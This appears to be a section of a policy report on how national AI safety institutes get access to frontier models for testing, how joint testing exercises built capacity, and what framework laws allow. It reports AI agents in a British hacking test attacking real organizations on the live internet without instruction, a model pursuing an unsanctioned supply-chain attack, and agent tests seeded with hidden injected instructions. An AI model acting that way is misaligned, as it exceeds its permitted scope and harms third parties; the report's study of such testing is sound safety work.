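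Testers also have to send far more prompts than a customer would. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their safeguards or carry out illicit tasks, or about 82,000 per model. Someone who tried that from an ordinary account would probably be banned fairly soon.

The American government's plan allows up to 30 days for testing before a release. That is enough for one round of the British institute's slowest tests, which are studies with human experts, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix a problem and for testers to check the fix.

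Computing power is a smaller obstacle for closed models than for open-weight ones. A closed model normally runs on the developer's computers, so testers only need machines for whatever the model is supposed to attack or operate. Testers have to run open-weight models themselves, and the largest need a lot of expensive hardware.

### Britain loses its access for 17 days

The American government began to control who could use new models several months before it turned its attention to the British institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This was probably the June episode in which export controls took two American models offline for 18 days. Nobody could use the models, perhaps because a company can't easily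 tell which of its users are foreign nationals. Such a rule would also prevent every foreign institute from using the models.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless describes a shift of power from the companies to the government.

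*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had released its new model without British testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) added that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the U.S. government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

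On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg.

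A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. That is a reasonable motive for a short delay, because a model that is good at finding security holes will find them in American systems too. The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But if Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the British institute had not tested before release, the policy was either new or had not previously prevented such testing.

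It is also unclear how far Anthropic acted on its own. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But two weeks before the press learned of any request, it already knew that Anthropic had withheld the model. The government most likely asked privately, since Anthropic's announcement mentions coordinating with the government.

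On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The institute could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, The Straits Times reported.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 on September 9, so the interruption lasted at least a month for its models.

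Lobbying worked quickly, but it doesn't guarantee Britain access next time. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to warn in a speech the following day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The legal change Narayan was due to announce would make operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI, but it would not let the institute demand access to a model.

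Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that such a power would require legislation. A law would help if a company were unwilling, but much less if the American government objected. If London told OpenAI to hand over a model and Washington told it not to, OpenAI would probably obey Washington and, if necessary, release the model late in Britain or not at all.

### What British testing found and what it cost

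The AI Security Institute published its most alarming result so far on December 1. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger defenses, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

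Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary ChatGPT user couldn't simply repeat the attack. Even so, going from a weakly defended network to this one in eight months is very fast progress.

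The result also shows why a developer's cooperation matters. Without OpenAI's help, the institute could have tested only the public version, which might have refused. The result is weaker evidence that access before release is back, because the institute published it after OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other companies' models.

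Using GPT-6.2 Astra was cheap. The median cost was $168 per run, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. The main expenses are employing people who can build a realistic network and making sure that a model with hacking skills attacks nothing outside it.

The institute had failed at the second of these tasks that summer. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, explains that staff deliberately test models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. This makes a hacking test more realistic, because real attackers also have internet access. On July 28, the security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems.

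The transfers came from a test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge. The institute had run it 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 percent, an agent acted against real people and organizations on the live internet without being told to. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI did this. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then paused its riskiest cyber tests.

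The pause lasted about two months. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidered how they design tests and their environments before resuming most testing around October 1. Several of the institute's teams worked on these changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

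Britain's own security problem therefore stopped its most dangerous tests for much longer than the American request did. The two interruptions partly overlapped, so the request may have prevented less testing than the headlines suggested.

The British institute had a security team that noticed the transfers, and it could call on a national cyber agency. A country with only a few evaluators might not notice that an agent had left the test until a victim complained. That risk makes Kim Myung-joo's request for a Korean test facility cut off from outside networks seem sensible, although tests there couldn't reveal everything a model would do with internet access.

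After the incident, Britain's AI Security Institute published an analysis on October 23 of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning one through software or suppliers that the real target depends on. It also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. Other countries can use the tool without going through a similar incident themselves.

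### Korea has tested 42 models, none before release

Korea's science ministry told Money Today in August 2026 that its AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for hacking skills. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that none of these evaluations was done before release. Korea has no legal or institutional channel for companies to hand over unreleased models, and the ministry did not answer when asked whether it would create one.

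The total seems to be a few months old. According to ZDNet Korea, the institute published a list in May of 42 models tested from January 2025 to April 2026. Either it finished no further evaluations by August, or the ministry reused the old number.

The list gave the models' names and what the institute had tested them for, but no scores. If all six of the institute's technical evaluators had worked there for the whole 16 months, they would have had about ten weeks of one person's time for each model. That is enough for a decent set of automated tests, but not for many studies with human experts.

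Korea has never tested a model before release, not even a Korean one, which no foreign government could have stopped it from testing. Lack of access to foreign companies' models is therefore only part of the reason. The lack of a channel for pre-release testing matters at least as much, and Korea could set one up by itself.

The best-known Korean evaluation is of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the ministry announced the results on December 29, 2025. Kanana did better than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks.

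The two foreign models were weak comparisons for Kanana, since both were open-weight models from mid-2024 and about a year and a half old at the time. The choice may be fair if the ministry wanted models of similar size, but the results don't show a Korean buyer whether Kanana is safer than the models most people would otherwise use. They do show that the institute could run its own tools on a domestic model and two foreign ones without asking anyone abroad.

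In June 2026, the institute decided to publish more. It began with a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore, in which it called the models A, B and C. Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that the institute would publish as much as possible about future evaluations unless the company refused, but might leave out some models' names if a company asked.

This is better than a list without scores, but it lets companies choose which results the public sees. Companies will agree to publish good results and ask for anonymity when results are bad, so readers would get too favorable a picture of Korean testing and of the models. ZDNet Korea reports that people in the industry already suspect the institute kept quiet partly to avoid showing how far the government-backed Korean models are behind the foreign ones.

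A testing body that depends on companies' goodwill would find it hard to drop such a rule, because a company that expects to be embarrassed may refuse the next test. But the institute doesn't need anyone's consent to test open-weight models, so it could publish those results in full.

Korea has started signing agreements with AI developers that might lead to earlier access to their models. The ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic on June 18, and the institute signed one with OpenAI on June 17. The OpenAI agreement covers sharing methods for testing high-risk areas and running joint tests with the institute's Korean-language data. Under the Anthropic agreement, the partners plan to attack AI agents in simulations and assess misuse in Korean. These agreements could improve Korean tests considerably, but seven weeks after the last one was signed,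 Korea had not yet tested any model before release.

### Whether other governments publish almost nothing

The ministry defended Korea's record by telling Money Today that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. By its count, Britain had published them only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never published any.

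The ministry's description of Britain was about right for a while. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart did run two joint projects, testing OpenAI's o1 and a model from Anthropic before release and publishing the results. Raconteur also counted only two detailed British evaluations, at a time when the institute had tested 22 other models without naming them.

That claim was out of date by August 2026. The British institute had published an evaluation in April that named Claude Mythos Preview. Money Today's own article mentions another British report, on an OpenAI model that the institute had received before release. The model completed a 32-step attack in two out of ten attempts. The ministry could reply that these reports cover only hacking, whereas the Kanana evaluation was a broader safety test, but "two joint projects" still leaves out the British results that companies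 and security agencies care about most.

The claim is more plausible for the smaller institutes. The report on the Network's ten-language exercise, for example, didn't say which model got which score, and the American center has stopped publishing its reports on particular systems. Korea is therefore not unusually secretive, but it can't justify its secrecy by pointing to Britain.

### The American framework is voluntary

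Money Today contrasts Korea with the United States, where it wrongly says major AI companies must undergo a government "stress test" before releasing a model. The article itself calls the American plan "autonomous", which is probably a machine translation of the Korean word for "voluntary".

The plan comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a voluntary framework. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. When the White House completed the framework in early August, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government was inviting companies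 to take part, not compelling them.

Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works:

1. National security agencies develop a classified test of hacking skill and set a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model reaches it. One that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
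3. The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) and Money Today describe the 30 days as coming before release. The Federation of American Scientists says, more specifically, that they come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. A foreign institute has no obvious place in this sequence. If it had to wait until the trusted partners had the model, it might get access only a few days before the public, or no earlier at all.

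OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part in pre-release testing by the American center, according to Money Today. Meta attended a White House meeting about the plan on August 4 but does not take part. The center's agreements are also voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive calls them a significant reversal for an administration that had abolished earlier security reviews as too burdensome. The White House changed its position after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. At the time, the White House was also considering compulsory reviews of all new models.

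The framework is legally voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse because they have seen the government take Anthropic's models offline and ask OpenAI to limit a release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Straits Times reports that on October 9 President Trump's AI task force also said developers must report security incidents with their models, but this does not require them to submit to tests.

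The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders can't check its details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the framework's completion on August 3, and five weeks later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. Conner writes that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain therefore cannot tell whether the September request was an exception or an early example of the normal procedure.

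The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the same NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centers check the assessments, since they already have the secure facilities and technical staff. The secrecy is an even bigger problem for other countries. Korea can't use a classified American result to decide whether a model is safe for Korean companies, and it can't repeat the test because it isn't allowed to see it.

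Participants in the White House meeting also discussed leaving open-weight models out of the tests, which would exempt the models whose release nobody can undo. The usual defense would hold only while open-weight models are less capable than the closed ones the government has already tested, because only then would the government know roughly what to expect from them. That defense also leaves out how easily users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

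The American case suggests that a home government has leverage over AI companies even without a testing law. It can pressure a company through export controls, and the company's staff and computers are mostly within its reach. A foreign government has little of this leverage unless it controls access to a large market. The EU does, and its AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models.

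### Open-weight models as a way round

A government that can't get access to a closed model before release can still download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards, test it for as long as it likes and publish whatever it finds.

How useful this is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and estimates differ. The AI Security Institute puts the lag in hacking skill at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts it at six to seven. The gap looks smaller on general benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one about six.

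A lag of several months matters because models are improving quickly. Claude Mythos Preview completed the easier British simulation in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, a country that relied on downloadable models would have seen similar skill in its own tests between August and November. By December, Britain was reporting on models that could break into a much better defended network.

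These estimates also measure the lag from the day a company releases a closed model. The company has the model earlier and may be using stronger ones internally, so the lag behind the best models in existence is longer. In its first year, the AI Security Institute focused on models likely to match or surpass the best of the time, which open-weight models rarely do.

A late test still shows a government what anyone with enough computing power can do now, because a criminal can download the same model and remove the same safeguards. For a ministry that has to protect hospitals this winter, knowing this may be more urgent than knowing what an unreleased American model could do. As the lag shrinks, open-weight models become a better substitute for access, but governments get less warning before everyone has the same abilities.

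Testing open-weight models also reveals little about the safeguards of closed ones. If most Koreans use ChatGPT, testing DeepSeek won't show the institute how well OpenAI protects them. But the institute can ask ChatGPT about jeonse fraud through an ordinary account. This finds problems only after release, which is often soon enough for harms that a developer can fix with an update. The access problem therefore weakens the case for tests under national control more than the case for local tests.

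A state that downloads a model still needs staff and computers to test it. Korea's five GPU servers may be too few for the largest open-weight models, so more hardware would probably help Korean testing more in the short run than another agreement with an American company. The future supply of open-weight models is also uncertain, because most of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which could decide to keep their next ones closed.

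### What would show that access is secure

A state has secure access if it can still test a model when the developer or the developer's government would prefer that it didn't. Britain's years of smooth access before September 2026 did not show that its access was secure, because nobody powerful had objected.

The British institute could start by publishing when it got access to each major American model released since October, how long the access lasted, and whether it could switch off the safeguards. This would not reveal any dangerous findings. If the records showed several weeks with each model, including those that Washington considered sensitive, Britain could reasonably say that the reversal had worked. If they showed only a few days with some models and no access to Anthropic's, that would suggest the White House had only softened its policy.

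A written American commitment would be stronger evidence. The White House could publish the parts of its framework that concern foreign governments and say which institutes may test a model, and at what stage. A later administration could withdraw the commitment, but it would have to do so openly. British legislation would add protection against a company that lost interest, and having both would be much better than having only one.

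It would also help to see the institute publish a result that a developer disliked and still receive that developer's next model on the usual terms. The December report on GPT-6.2 Astra may turn out to be such a case, although a company that advertises its models' abilities may not object to a finding that they are very good at hacking.

Korea could start with the easier step of setting up a legal channel and testing one Korean model before release, perhaps Kakao's next one. If its six evaluators can produce useful results in time for Kakao to act on them, Korea can cite that test when it asks OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test their models before release.

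## Does joint testing build capacity in every member?

An institute can also learn to test by working with others. The Network has run three joint testing exercises. If they work as training, a member such as Kenya should be better able to test a model alone afterwards. But the exercises may only divide up the work, in which case the same few institutes get the practice each time.

### The pilot of 2024

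The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, shortly before the Network's first meeting. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes gave three public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. GSM8K consists of school math problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU compares a model's performance in 14 languages.

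The members knew that at least the first two tests were probably saturated, meaning good models all score so high that the test no longer separates them. They used the tests anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, not how good Llama was. An easy test suits that purpose well because if three teams give the same model the same school math and get different scores, the likely cause is something the teams did.

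The three teams got different scores, although they all showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans got 96.4 percent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporeans 89.9, even though the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, so the test software, not the model, caused more than 60 percent of the mistakes Singapore had first counted.

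The differences on SQuAD2.0 were deliberate. The British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans had it reason first and spent extra time improving their instructions. On a scale that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. None of these scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the British one is closer to how it responds to a simple request.

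Only the Americans ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of the gap may be because the Americans wrote the worked examples in English for every language.

The three teams met every week and fixed each other's code, which is probably as good as any training. The other seven members gave input and discussed the results.

### The agentic exercise of 2025

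The third exercise, in July 2025, was much larger and tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents with simulated tools, working through 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user wanted something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's data or money to someone else. Sometimes the risk was carelessness, as when a user asked the agent to post a few tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused a criminal task but failed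 if it refused a harmless one.

The larger, closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent. Neither passed more than 57 percent in any language. The chat models in the February exercise had done far better. Seah and colleagues think agents may be harder to make safe, though they warn that the two exercises used different models and topics.

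Some of these failures had little to do with safety. In English, the agents were unable to complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. In Farsi, they sometimes appeared cautious only because they couldn't use the tools well enough to follow a hidden instruction. The Canadian team that analyzed the Farsi results expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

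The two automated judges were also worse at scoring agents than at scoring chat. On average, they disagreed with the human scorers on 23 and 28 percent of tasks, and one disagreed on 41 percent in its worst language. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

In the British strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. With the standard instructions, the models succeeded in about 57 and 68 percent of attempts at the easier set, Intercode, and in 8 and 11 percent at the harder one, Cybench. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. Letting the models write twice as much made almost no difference.

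Faults in the test may have mattered more. Signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as encrypt.txt when it was called encrypt.py, and that error ruined four of ten attempts.

The published findings also contain a mix-up that could lead readers to tune the wrong model. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the swap. The detailed analysis is probably right, since it also explains that Model F was less sensitive because its other settings limited the randomness.

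### Shared tools and a shared guide

The exercises used two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both send questions to a model, handle errors and record the answers, and both come with many public tests installed. An institute without one has to write its own code, and the pilot showed that a small flaw in that code can easily change a score. The pilot's teams used both programs, partly to see how well they could work together. In July 2025, Singapore ran its strand on Moonshot, while the British strand used Inspect.

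*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that Inspect spreads the capacity to test even where governments don't share authority. Inspect does make the software available, but a country that downloads it still needs computers, access to models, and someone who can spot problems such as a reference to a file, encrypt.txt, that doesn't exist.

The Network's guide is meant to help with the last of these. According to UK AISI, members completed it around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside a large machine-learning conference. The guide is for outside evaluators, including companies. Much of its advice would have prevented the problems in the exercises: trying a small run first, keeping complete logs, reading the transcripts of failed attempts, and checking automated judges against human scores.

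The guide also tells evaluators to keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score. If a team rewrites its instructions until the model does well on certain questions, then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the rewriting. As a starting point, the guide suggests experimenting on two to five questions, adjusting the test on 70 to 80 percent, and scoring the remaining 20 to 30 percent. With a small test, this leaves few questions to score. If Kenya applied it to the 156 Kiswahili tasks, it would have 31 to 47 left for the score, and each answer would move the result by two or three percentage points.

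The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarizes what the guide leaves out. The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It doesn't explain how to write new tests or interpret results, and it excludes agents, tests of safeguards and uplift studies. A new team in Nairobi could learn from it how to run somebody else's multiple-choice test, but not how to write fraud tasks for agents, which Kenya's staff had already done a year earlier.

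Members plan to cover agents next. The guide also doesn't cover what evaluators with little money should do first. In a companion paper, France's INESIA recommends that these evaluators start by asking which decision a test could change, then run a quick version and test in more depth only if it finds something.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues examine what each member did in the three exercises and distinguish two kinds of control. *Design authority* is control over which tasks to use in a test, what counts as harm, how to score the answers and what to write about them. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computers, data, money and access to models that a test depends on, and over the terms on which others may use them.

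An institute can have one without the other. A member may also have only partial design authority, for example when it contributes tasks to a test but somebody else sets the definitions and scoring.

Adan and colleagues made one record for each member in each exercise. That gives 29 records, since the United States skipped the third. Seven of them are blank, because the pilot's report describes only the work of its three leads. The table shows what each member did in each exercise:

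| Member | Pilot, late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Analysis or translation | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Analysis or translation |
| Australia | Not documented | Helped design, ran models | Helped design, ran models |
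| France | Not documented | Helped design | Helped design, ran models |
| Korea | Not documented | Analysis or translation | Helped design, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Analysis or translation | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Analysis or translation | Analysis or translation |
| Kenya | Not documented | Analysis or translation | Helped design |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country with its own AI researchers, so poverty can't fully explain the lack of documented runs. Canadian staff translated and scored answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped analyze the hacking tests, which is close to what Kenya did.

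Kenya's part in the design grew. In February 2025, its staff scored and analyzed the Kiswahili answers. In July, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France also contributed tasks, but took them from an existing public test, so Kenya's were the only ones written for the exercise. Kenya's tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks. Other countries could adapt them. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

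Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot, supplied the scoring instructions and led the analysis. Kenyan staff co-authored the report, but Adan and colleagues found no sign that Kenya ran a model or has a right to run the test again.

More hopefully, the records also show that the number of members running models rose from four in February 2025 to six in July. France, Korea and the EU AI Office joined the group, while Japan, which had run its own tests in February, only translated, checked and scored in July. The increase could mean that members learn from one exercise and do more in the next. But France ran its July test on a model it hosted itself, and Korea's institute had been testing models on its own since January, so both may have gained their skills outside the Network.

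Adan and colleagues point out that the automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, isn't a member. But the pattern is weaker than it looks, because in the February exercise the judge did worst in Japanese, and Japan was one of the leads.

They also studied 12 African evaluation projects, which suggest that a lack of computers need not be the main obstacle. A team at South African universities tested models on tweets in five languages, using university computers and paid cloud services, without dedicated funding. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed about 20 hours on high-end chips for a speech recognition study. Leading chatbots are much larger than these models, but closed ones run on their developers' computers, not the testers'. Kenya's institute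 has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but no documented computers of its own.

All this evidence comes from published documents, and the leads probably described their own work more fully than other people's. Adan and colleagues therefore treat a missing role as unreported, not absent. A lot of work can also go unpublished. Korea's institute, for example, had tested dozens of models before it decided in June 2026 to start publishing the results, ZDNet Korea reported.

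The documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. They may have agreed to do the language work because they could help most there, and being able to divide work this way is one of the main arguments for pooling it. But a member that never runs a model doesn't learn how to, even if it chose its role.

### Whether the Network still counts without the United States

The United States withdrew from joint testing in steps. It helped lead the pilot, contributed only comments to the hacking analysis in February 2025, and did not take part in July. Because of this withdrawal, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal".

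The Network coped with this fairly well. The members held their largest exercise without the Americans, though the British strand used a version of Cybench from the American center. Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's institute, said in October 2025 that cooperation in the Network remained strong despite the changes in American policy (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Kim has an interest in saying so, but the Americans did return. In December 2025 their center hosted the members in San Diego, where they reached a first consensus on automated tests. NIST (2026) said that the consensus reflected many of the center's efforts, and promised that the center would keep advocating American interests in the Network.

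The July 2026 guide still lists the United States as a member, builds mainly on NIST's draft guidance and repeatedly refers readers to it. The United States has stopped running the joint tests but still has a lot of influence over how others run their tests.

The Network's joint testing seems to have stopped for everyone, which is a better reason to worry. The three exercises took place within about nine months, and Adan and colleagues, who looked for published exercises until October 2026, found none after July 2025. The American absence can't easily explain this, because the other members had just tested without the Americans. Members have met and written guidance since then, so the coordination is real, but reading a guide gives Kenya's staff much less practice than an exercise would.

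### Working in pairs

Some members have started to train together in smaller groups. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on October 8 and 9, 2026, with 30 participants. The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on multimodal red teaming, in which testers attack a model with images or sound as well as text.

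Later that month, officials from the two governments met in Seoul for their second consultation on AI and agreed to keep meeting regularly. Only diplomats had taken part in the first, in February, but other ministries joined the second, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席*.

Korea has a similar but more extensive arrangement with the United States. In August 2025, a month after the Americans skipped the joint exercise, the State Department supported a four-day workshop in Livermore, California, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It included practical exercises in red teaming and hacking, according to the Korean institute's own account, 인공지능안전연구소's *[워크숍 소식] 미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025). In January 2026, 11 Americans, including staff of the American testing center and two national laboratories, came to the institute in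 Pangyo for a follow-up with about 30 Korean researchers, according to 인공지능안전연구소 (2026).

Two institutes can go through each other's code line by line, as three did in the pilot, and they can discuss weapons more freely than ten could. Japan and Korea are well matched because both institutes are small and both have run models in a joint exercise. The two would learn more from running the same test and comparing the results than from presentations, which teach little on their own.

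The drawback is that countries choose partners with something to offer. The United States has good reasons to train an ally that has its own AI industry. The tasks and Kiswahili speakers Kenya can offer are valuable, but it has less bargaining power than Korea. Kenya is already a member of the Network, though, and it may benefit eventually from other partnerships, since the Japanese and Korean officials discussed working with more countries, including poorer ones.

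### What would show that capacity is spreading

Adan and colleagues propose five conditions that outsiders could check after any exercise. Each participant should lead at least one topic, including the scoring, and should get models and computers directly instead of through the lead. The terms of access should be in writing and last for several years. Someone should check the automated judges in every language. Participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tests they helped to build. Kenya's role in July 2025 partly met three of these conditions and failed the one on models and computers. The public record doesn't show what terms of access Kenya had.

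These conditions are mostly about rights, and an institute could meet them all and still test badly. The Network could check how well its members test by repeating its pilot with all ten. Each would run the same short test on the same open-weight model without seeing the others' results. If the scores were far apart, the members would see who needs help and could look for the cause together. This would cost very little because a saturated test would be enough.

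A harder test would be for Kenya to repeat the July 2025 exercise in Kiswahili on a newer model, with its own staff running the model and choosing the judge. Kenya would need to use all 156 tasks, because a single answer would change the score by ten points if it used only its own ten. Singapore could run the same tasks separately. The two scores wouldn't have to match, but Kenya's staff should be able to explain a large gap, as Singapore's did in 2024.

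The next report on a joint exercise could also state which members ran models, which did not, and whether those that did not had asked to. One sentence per member would answer the question Adan and colleagues had to leave open. The most convincing sign of capacity, however, would be if Kenya's institute tested a chatbot between exercises that a Kenyan bank or ministry wanted to use, without waiting for another member to organize the test.

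## What force do framework laws give to national tests?

A national institute that finds a serious danger in a model can require a fix only if the law gives it that power. Framework laws differ in who has to test, what counts as passing, who gets the result and what happens after a failure.

| Jurisdiction | Who must test | Against what | Who gets the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
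| Korea | Companies behind the very largest systems | Risks the company identifies; no pass mark | Science minister | Order to stop or correct; a fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring it |
| EU | Developers of models with "systemic risk"; the AI Office may test too | State-of-the-art methods; a code of practice | AI Office | Order to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
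| Japan | Nobody | Voluntary guidelines | Nobody in particular | Government advice |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | A standard with question counts and pass rates | Internet regulator | No registration, so no lawful public launch |
| Singapore | Nobody, under any general AI law | Voluntary frameworks | The company and its tester | Nothing, unless another law applies |

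Britain and the United States have no national framework law, so their institutes test by agreement.

### Korea's safety duties

Article 12 of Korea's AI Basic Act lets the science minister run the AI Safety Institute and the government fund it. The article gives the institute tasks such as analyzing risks, researching test methods and helping companies meet their safety duties, but no power to demand a model.

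A legal basis doesn't guarantee much money either. For 2027, the science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, and more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained these figures from the ministry, and 박 (2026) reports them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

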